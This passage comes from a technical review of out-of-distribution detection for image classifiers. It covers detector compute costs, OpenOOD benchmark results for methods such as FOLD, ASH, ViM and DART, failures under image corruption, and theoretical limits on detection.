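1. Measure each input's distance to both prototypes at every layer, and score the input by how much closer it is to the OOD one.
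2. Choose a threshold that splits the batch into two groups.
3. Drop inputs that lie too far from their group's prototype, and average the rest.
4. Move each stored prototype part of the way toward its group's new average.

The first batch has no prototypes yet, so DART splits it by MSP. DART needs neither training data nor a backward pass. With channel averages from the four stages of a ResNet-50, the prototypes would take 31 KB, and the distances in step 1 would take fewer than 8,000 multiply-adds. Lee and colleagues report that DART needs substantially less computation and memory than OODD, an earlier method that maintains a dictionary of OOD features. But batches with very few OOD inputs, or very few familiar ones, can make the prototypes unstable.

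### Replacing derivatives with formulas

Some indicators defined by derivatives don't require automatic differentiation. GradNorm's formula, for example, takes about 3,000 operations, although the last layer's gradient has 2 million entries.

FOLD saves even more. A matrix of second derivatives for all 25 million weights would have 625 trillion entries and take up 2.5 petabytes. Restricting it to the penultimate features leaves a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, but building that matrix for one image would still take about 4.2 billion multiply-adds. FOLD's formula computes the trace of this smaller matrix with only 2 million multiply-adds if the detector stores the length of every class's weight vector. Park and colleagues measured an inference time comparable to a standard forward pass, as expected from this count.

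These formulas rely on the last layer being linear, so ODIN, whose slopes depend on every layer, has no such shortcut.

### Fewer layers and early exits

Using fewer layers saves time only if the detector doesn't compute scores for the rest. Voyager scores all twelve CLIP layers before it chooses among them, so it saves no time this way. The five routers that make the choice need only about 1.5 million multiply-adds in total. The layer scores need far more, roughly 2.1 billion over twelve layers, because they also compare each of the image's 196 patches with the thousand class descriptions. That is about an eighth of the forward pass of CLIP's ViT-B/16. A detector with a fixed combination of three layers would need a quarter as many multiply-adds for its scores.

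An early exit goes further by skipping part of the network. Dadalto and colleagues' method, MOOD (unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name), uses a network with a classifier after each of several layers. For each input, it selects one of these layers to reduce computation. An operator can't add MOOD to an ordinary finished network because it requires this architecture.

A distance to stored class means needs no extra classifier, so it could provide an early exit in an ordinary ResNet-50. The initial layer and first two stages take about 1.8 billion multiply-adds. Rejecting an input at that point saves the remaining 2.3 billion, or 56% of the forward pass, compared with 20% after the third stage.

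The average saving also depends on how many inputs leave early. If the detector rejects 10% of inputs after the second stage, it saves 5.6% of the total computation, minus the computation the indicator uses. Early rejection is worthwhile mainly when many inputs are far-OOD, the kind that early layers help to detect.

### A cheap score that triggers a costly one

An operator can compute a cheap score for every input and run an expensive check only when that score is high. If the cheap score costs c₁, the expensive check costs c₂, and a share q of the inputs triggers it, the average cost is

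c₁ + q · c₂

*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization* uses this idea to avoid unnecessary searches. It computes an OOD score for the unmodified input and starts the search only if the score exceeds a threshold. If each search takes 60 evaluations and a tenth of the inputs exceed the threshold, the average is about 7 evaluations per input. Skipping the search for images that are already upright also helps accuracy, because transforming them can make the classifier's answer worse. But some inputs that need correcting fall below the threshold, so accuracy on transformed inputs is lower than when the method searches every time.

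The same arrangement works for two detectors. Running exact nearest-neighbour search on only the fifth of inputs with the highest energy would reduce its average compute on a ResNet-50 from 2.6 billion to about 0.5 billion multiply-adds. However, an OOD input with low energy would then never reach the second detector. On the *ViM* paper's ResNet, energy missed many texture images that feature distances detected easily, so using energy as the trigger would lose much of the benefit of the distance search. A nearest-neighbour search over 1% of the features would be a better trigger, because it is sensitive to the same kind of deviation as the full search and takes only 0.6% of the compute of a forward pass.

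Running the slow check only when triggered lowers the average time per input but not the worst case. A system with a deadline for every input must still leave time for the check, and a sudden run of unfamiliar inputs can trigger it many times in a row. Batching also reduces the time saved. If a GPU processes 128 inputs together and each has a 5% chance of triggering the check, nearly every batch contains at least one that does, and the whole batch may have to wait for it.

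## How well the indicators detect, and where they fail

Park and colleagues compared FOLD with thirteen earlier detectors on the four OpenOOD image benchmarks. The table gives their results for nine indicators. The earlier detectors' figures come from OpenOOD v1.5. Each cell shows AUROC followed by FPR95, both as percentages averaged over all the OOD test sets. FPR95 here is the share of ID images wrongly flagged, as OpenOOD defines it. The network is a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 for the other three benchmarks.

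| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8 / 37.2 | 78.6 / 57.4 | 87.4 / 43.2 | 81.6 / 57.1 |
| Energy | 90.0 / 48.2 | 80.2 / 56.3 | 87.5 / 45.0 | 84.0 / 50.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 87.9 / 38.1 | 65.8 / 76.0 | 69.6 / 68.6 | 66.7 / 71.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.4 / 29.9 | 82.0 / 53.7 | 85.9 / 41.1 | 82.6 / 50.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.2 / 27.5 | 81.7 / 56.2 | 88.5 / 40.4 | 82.6 / 48.8 |
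| ViM | 91.9 / 31.7 | 79.5 / 54.7 | 86.2 / 40.0 | 84.4 / 43.3 |
| ReAct | 89.3 / 51.1 | 80.5 / 54.9 | 88.1 / 42.1 | 87.2 / 42.5 |
| ASH | 77.4 / 81.6 | 79.8 / 61.4 | 89.3 / 42.3 | 88.7 / 37.0 |
| FOLD | 92.5 / 29.4 | 81.9 / 51.6 | 88.7 / 40.3 | 85.7 / 48.4 |

The ranking of methods depends on the dataset. ASH has the lowest AUROC on CIFAR-10 (77.4%) and the highest on ImageNet-1K (88.7%), while nearest neighbours drops from second place on CIFAR-10 to near the bottom on ImageNet-1K. The larger network used for ImageNet-1K can't be the whole reason, because ASH also comes first on ImageNet-200 with a ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues also found no single winner among the methods they tested.

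The best methods improve modestly on MSP, the 2016 baseline. The highest AUROC in each column is about 2 to 3 points above MSP's on three of the benchmarks and 7 points above it on ImageNet-1K. Mahalanobis without feature normalisation is worse than MSP on every benchmark, but Müller and Hein found that normalisation helps on most networks.

FOLD has the best average AUROC of the nine, at 87.2%, but its exponent was chosen with OOD validation images. AutoFOLD, which chooses the exponent using only ID images, averages 86.2%, the same as nearest neighbours and just below ReAct at 86.3%. Combining FOLD with ReAct's clipping raises the average to 87.9%.

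Detectors with similar AUROCs can have very different false-alarm rates. On CIFAR-10, MSP and energy differ by only 0.2 points in AUROC, but at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images, MSP flags 37% of familiar images and energy flags 48%. That threshold depends on the OOD images that look most familiar, and energy places those images further into the range of scores that familiar images get.

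### Near-OOD and far-OOD inputs

These averages give more weight to far-OOD detection, because four of the six OOD sets for CIFAR and three of the five for ImageNet are far-OOD. The next table separates the two groups, with near-OOD AUROC first in each cell.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
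| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 75.0 / 81.7 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| FOLD | 90.6 / 93.4 | 80.7 / 82.6 | 78.4 / 90.6 |

The best results on ImageNet-1K are 10.5 points above MSP for far-OOD images but only 2.4 points above it for near-OOD images. Nearest neighbours and ViM do well on far-OOD images but worse than MSP on near-OOD ones. The benchmark's designers put the hardest sets in the near group, so some gap is expected. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

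ViM's AUROC is 98.0% on textures but 65.5% on SSB-hard, the set of further ImageNet categories. Catching 95% of SSB-hard images with any of the nine indicators in the table means also flagging at least 73% of ordinary ImageNet images. ASH can catch 95% of the plant and animal photographs in iNaturalist while flagging only 14% of ordinary ImageNet images.

On CIFAR-100, MSP and energy detect near-OOD images slightly better than far-OOD ones, the reverse of the usual order. MSP's AUROC is 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group. It separates Tiny ImageNet photographs from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 82.1%, but handwritten digits with only 76.1%. The network can thus give a confident answer on an image that a person would easily see doesn't belong. The distance-based indicators keep the usual order on CIFAR-100, probably because a digit's features can be far from the training features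 even when one of its logits is high.

### The network and its training

Changing the network can reorder the indicators even when the dataset stays the same. Park and colleagues tested four more convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K, with these average AUROCs, in per cent:

| | RegNet | DenseNet | Wide ResNet | ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.1 | 79.8 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| Energy | 92.8 | 82.5 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
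| Nearest neighbours | 91.7 | 72.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| ReAct | 84.9 | 83.8 | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 | 88.9 |
| FOLD | 93.8 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 85.1 |

ASH is the best of these on the ResNeXt and the worst on the RegNet, where it is 10 points below MSP. The nearest-neighbour method does well on the RegNet and poorly on the DenseNet. FOLD and energy are both more consistent, and energy is never more than 1.1 points behind FOLD. The differences are larger on vision transformers, where Guglielmo and Masana found that one version of ASH did far worse than guessing.

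A more accurate classifier does not necessarily make OOD inputs easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues tested two vision transformers that classified about 81% of ImageNet images correctly and a ResNet-50 that classified 76% correctly. The transformers had no clear advantage in OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the detectors suit convolutional networks better, since researchers designed most of them for such networks.

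The training recipe also affects detection. AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each training image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2% on an ImageNet-1K ResNet-50. That gain is larger than ASH's advantage over MSP with ordinary training. AugMix improved MSP less, from 76.0% to 77.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make a network rely less on patterns that just happen to occur with a class, which OOD images may also contain.

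A training recipe can also help one indicator and harm another. RegMixup, which adds blends of two images to the training data, raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 from 83.3% to 84.1% but lowered ASH's from 82.4% to 79.4%. An operator who downloads a network therefore can't assume that published results for the same architecture apply to it.

Detection results vary between training runs that differ only in random seed. Over three such runs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of AUROC was 2.6 points for ASH on far-OOD inputs and 2.4 points for Mahalanobis on near-OOD inputs. For nearest neighbours, it was at most 0.2 points on both kinds of input.

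### Flaws in the benchmarks

Some OOD test sets contain images of classes that the network knows, which lowers the score of even a perfect detector. If 10% of an OOD set is really in-distribution, a detector that separates all the true OOD images from familiar ones has an AUROC of only 95%, because it can do no better than chance on the mislabelled 10%.

How much mislabelled images in the OOD set raise a very good detector's FPR95 depends on which class counts as positive. Suppose a tenth of the set is really ID. If OOD counts as positive, as in OpenOOD, the threshold must flag 95% of the set, including all the true OOD images and half of the mislabelled ones. The mislabelled images are like any other ID images, so the detector also flags half of the ID images, and its FPR95 is 50%. If ID counts as positive, the detector wrongly accepts 95% of the mislabelled tenth, and its FPR95 is 9.5%.

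Other benchmark flaws make detection look too easy. Zhang and colleagues exclude two once-popular test sets, resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because the images contain obvious artefacts that a detector can pick up regardless of content. In the first version of OpenOOD, the example OOD images used to train some methods shared classes with the OOD test sets, so for those methods the test amounted to ordinary classification of known classes.

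Tuning can have a similar, weaker effect. For the CIFAR benchmarks, OpenOOD's OOD validation images come from 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet, and FOLD's results suggest that tuning on these images favours some kinds of OOD input. The table compares FOLD's AUROC (%) on CIFAR-100 when its exponent is tuned on these images and when AutoFOLD chooses it from ID images alone.

| OOD set | Tuned on OOD images | Tuned on ID images |
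|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 71.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 79.4 | 72.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 82.3 | 83.8 |
| House numbers | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| Textures | 83.1 | 85.2 |

Tuning on photographs of objects improves detection of other photographs of objects and scenes, but slightly worsens detection of digits and textures. The benefit may not carry over to OOD inputs that look nothing like the validation images.

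Training on example OOD images has this effect more strongly. Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be unsure about such examples, has the best near-OOD AUROC in OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 test, at 88.3%. Its examples come from ImageNet classes and resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. On far-OOD images it scores 81.4%, lower than relative Mahalanobis scores on an ordinary network.

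### Familiar classes that look different

In the standard tests, the in-distribution (ID) images closely resemble the training images. OpenOOD's full-spectrum test adds corrupted and restyled images to the ID set, which lowers the near-OOD AUROC of most methods on ImageNet-1K by more than 10 points. MSP's AUROC falls from 76.0% to 60.8%, so it has trouble distinguishing images of new classes from corrupted or restyled images of known ones.

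Zhang and colleagues count it as an error when a detector flags these images. But the ResNet-50 labels only 54% of the enlarged in-distribution set correctly, so many of the false alarms in this test would warn an operator about a wrong answer.

Lee and colleagues, who introduced DART, study shifts that affect familiar and OOD images alike, as fog affects everything a car's camera sees. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to ImageNet and five OOD sets at the highest standard severity. Every batch had 100 familiar and 100 OOD images. The table gives the average AUROC for a ResNet-50, in per cent.

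| | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.4 | 61.7 |
| Energy | 89.6 | 60.8 |
| ASH | 93.4 | 63.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 88.1 | 58.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.0 | 22.2 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 92.9 | 75.9 |
| ViM | 87.6 | 21.0 |
| ODIN | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| DART | 95.4 | 87.4 |

DART's clean figure comes from a separate test of its settings, in which it scored 88.0% on corrupted images.

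ViM's AUROC of 21.0% is far below chance, which means it usually scored corrupted ImageNet images as more unusual than corrupted OOD images. This can happen when a score measures distance from the training average. For example, if a feature averages 0 on the training images, and fog shifts it to 10 on ImageNet images and 7 on OOD images, the ImageNet images are farther from the average and are wrongly ranked as more unusual.

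Dividing the features by their length prevents much of this damage to the Mahalanobis distance, so changes in feature length probably explain a large part of the collapse. The collapse also depends on the network. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with AugMix, corruption lowered ViM's AUROC only from 75.6% to 62.9%.

### How DART follows the shift

In the fog example, the two groups are still 3 apart, so a detector could separate them if it knew their new averages. DART estimates these averages from the incoming images and stores them as its two prototypes for each layer. Its indicator at one layer is

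d_ID / (d_ID + d_OOD)

where d_ID and d_OOD are the distances from the input's features to the two prototypes. With prototypes at 10 and 7, an image at 9 gets 1/3, or 0.33, and an image at 7.5 gets 2.5/3, or 0.83.

DART averages its score over several layers because the best layer depends on the type of corruption. On CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise made in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs harder to separate in late layers, while defocus blur made them harder to separate in early layers.

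DART splits each batch into familiar and OOD inputs using Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that puts the two groups' averages farthest apart, taking group sizes into account. It then sets each prototype to 80% of its old value plus 20% of its group's new average.

If the two prototypes are swapped, DART assigns familiar inputs to the OOD prototype and then updates that prototype with their features, which reinforces the error. To correct this, it compares both prototypes every tenth batch with the average features of the inputs that have a high softmax probability, and swaps them back if the OOD prototype is much closer to that average. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, this check raised the average AUROC from 74.3% to 77.7%.

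### When DART's assumptions fail

The main tests used batches that were half OOD, which is far from most deployments. Lee and colleagues varied the share, with ImageNet as ID data and iNaturalist as OOD data:

| Share of OOD images | AUROC, standard DART | AUROC, balanced start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.5 | – |
| 20% | 93.9 | – |
| 10% | 70.3 | 96.2 |
| 5% | – | 95.3 |
| 1% | – | 89.2 |

Performance drops sharply when only a tenth of the images are OOD. Otsu's method always splits a batch in two, so when OOD images are rare, the "OOD" group probably contains many familiar ones. The last column shows results for a version that starts with five half-OOD batches and then updates its prototypes more slowly. This works much better, but at the usual batch size those five batches contain 500 OOD images, so an operator who can arrange such a start already has a good sample of the OOD inputs to come.

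DART also relies on the OOD inputs resembling one another, because it represents them with one prototype. Its AUROC stayed above 91% with two OOD sets mixed, but fell to 68.1% with all five. On corrupted images, it had a similar weakness that the average doesn't show. It scored more than 99% on scenes and on iNaturalist, but only 58.8% on ImageNet-O, a varied set of objects from outside ImageNet's classes.

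Images that arrive one at a time are also difficult, because a single image can't be split into two groups. Lee and colleagues started a RegNet version with 20 images, half of them OOD, and assigned each new image to the nearer prototype. On one set of scenes, AUROC was 68.7%, compared with 96.3% for normal batches.

DART failed most severely when corruption affected familiar images more than OOD images. Its AUROC fell below 0.4%, meaning it ranked almost every pair of familiar and OOD images in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues suspect that the heavily corrupted familiar images had lower softmax probabilities than the OOD images, so the check for swapped prototypes failed. They consider such a difference in corruption unlikely when all inputs share an environment. But conditions can vary within one scene, since fog obscures distant objects more than near ones.

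DART is also not clearly the best method under corruption. ODIN nearly matches DART's AUROC on the ResNet-50, and on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, OODD, which keeps a dictionary of features, scored 83.6% to DART's 77.7%. ODIN's AUROC unexpectedly rose from 73.2% to 86.5% when the images were corrupted. Corruption removes information about what an image shows, so ODIN may be detecting something else, such as a difference in how the familiar and OOD sets were processed.

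### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Tracking a shift helps only if the network's features separate familiar inputs from OOD ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training does not push a classifier to learn such features, because it rewards telling the known classes apart. Whatever makes an input new may be irrelevant to that task, so the network may not represent it.

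Li and colleagues' simplest example is a ResNet-18 trained only on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. To recognise a cat, the network only has to distinguish it from vehicles, and features that do this also respond to dogs. When they used dogs as OOD data, the features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. Logit-based indicators can't recover the difference, since the logits are computed from the same features.

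Li and colleagues measured how well the features of larger networks separate in-distribution (ID) from out-of-distribution (OOD) images, using two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For each OOD set, they trained a linear classifier on the penultimate features of both ID and OOD images, then tested it on new images from the same two sources. No real detector has such training data, yet even this classifier couldn't separate the two groups cleanly on the harder OOD sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features.

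Even when the features contain the difference, a detector may not be able to identify which ones matter. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 principal directions and used OOD data to choose the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one OOD set worked poorly for others. With a small vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect new object classes made textures and iNaturalist images significantly harder to detect. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM also try to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions, but must identify those directions using only ID data.

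Li and colleagues separately object that MSP, entropy and similar scores measure uncertainty about which known class is correct rather than whether any of them is. In the husky photograph that might also show a malamute, for example, the breed is uncertain but the image is still familiar. A classifier of cats and dogs may label an airplane "cat" with high confidence because the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs.

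They conclude that no simple change can fix these methods. They extend the criticism to methods that combine features and logits, larger models, ensembles, outlier exposure and generative models.

### Replies to the objection

Indicators that answer the "wrong" question often still help detect out-of-distribution inputs. In the benchmark results, most indicators have an AUROC well above 70% even on near-OOD images, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such methods sometimes achieve reasonable results. This fits Pearce and colleagues' account of why confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar images, though the three-class network shows how this tendency can fail.

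The error that Li and colleagues call irreducible may also be smaller than it appears in their test. The test uses a linear classifier, which can miss differences that a nonlinear one would find. The classifier also reads only the penultimate layer, and combining several layers can greatly improve far-OOD detection. Their experiment on choosing directions uses plain Mahalanobis, the weakest indicator in the benchmark table, so other indicators may gain less from choosing directions.

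Another reply is that an operator may want to know when the network's answer is wrong. If these monitors detect wrong answers, as Dario and colleagues argue, flagging the husky is reasonable, since the network may well have chosen the wrong breed. But the airplane labelled "cat" is still a failure, because the network is confident in a wrong answer. This reply answers only half of the objection to confidence scores.

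Features learned without class labels partly address this problem. Zhang and colleagues added a linear classifier for ImageNet's classes to DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a very large set of images without class labels. It detected OOD images better than a transformer of the same size trained only to classify ImageNet, in every setting they tried. This supports Li and colleagues' diagnosis, since a network that doesn't learn from class labels is less likely to discard information the classes don't need. But DINOv2's training data may have included images like those in the OOD sets, so the result doesn't settle whether the network can detect images unlike its training data.

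### What no detector can guarantee

Some limits apply whatever features a detector reads. Let V be the total variation distance between the ID and OOD distributions of those features, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of values. For any threshold,

share of OOD inputs flagged ≤ share of ID inputs flagged + V

If V is 0.6, a detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs can catch at most 65% of OOD inputs. Each layer is computed from the one before, so V can shrink but never grow from one layer to the next. Reading earlier layers can therefore raise the maximum detection rate, although it may be harder to find an indicator that reaches it.

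Not knowing the OOD distribution also limits detection. OOD detection is *learnable* for a set of possible OOD sources if some procedure, given enough ID data, approaches the best possible detector for every source in the set. This can be impossible even with only two sources. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with mean 0 on all inputs, but its standard deviation is 1 on ID inputs, 2 on inputs from one OOD source, and 0.5 on inputs from the other.

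| Indicator | AUROC, wide source | AUROC, narrow source |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean | 70% | 30% |
| The same with the sign flipped | 30% | 70% |

The best indicator for the wide source is the distance from the mean, and the best for the narrow source is the same distance with its sign reversed. The ID data are identical in both cases, so adding more can't determine which sign is right. DMS, the batch-normalisation indicator that scored 22.7% on scene photographs, is a real example of an indicator with the wrong sign for its OOD data.

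Detection is harder when OOD inputs can come from any source. If a detector accepts some region outside the training distribution, it will miss every input from a source confined to that region. Avoiding this would require knowing exactly where the training distribution ends, which a finite training set can't show. People can also deliberately build inputs that these detectors classify as in-distribution.

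The usual reply is that OOD inputs come from a limited range of sources in practice. OpenOOD's definition, for example, rules out almost all overlap between ID and OOD inputs, but their features can still overlap, as the cats and dogs example shows. Lee and colleagues instead argue that the environment limits which inputs a model receives. A car may meet an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, but its camera won't suddenly receive satellite images.

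With enough knowledge of the OOD source, a guarantee is possible. Lee and colleagues consider the line between the average ID features and the average OOD features, with the threshold halfway along it. If the averages are a distance D apart and the variance of each group along that line is at most κ, the share of either group on the wrong side is at most

4κ / D²

With κ = 1 and D = 10, this is 4%. The bound assumes the detector has the true averages, but DART has to estimate them from its own predictions of which inputs are OOD.
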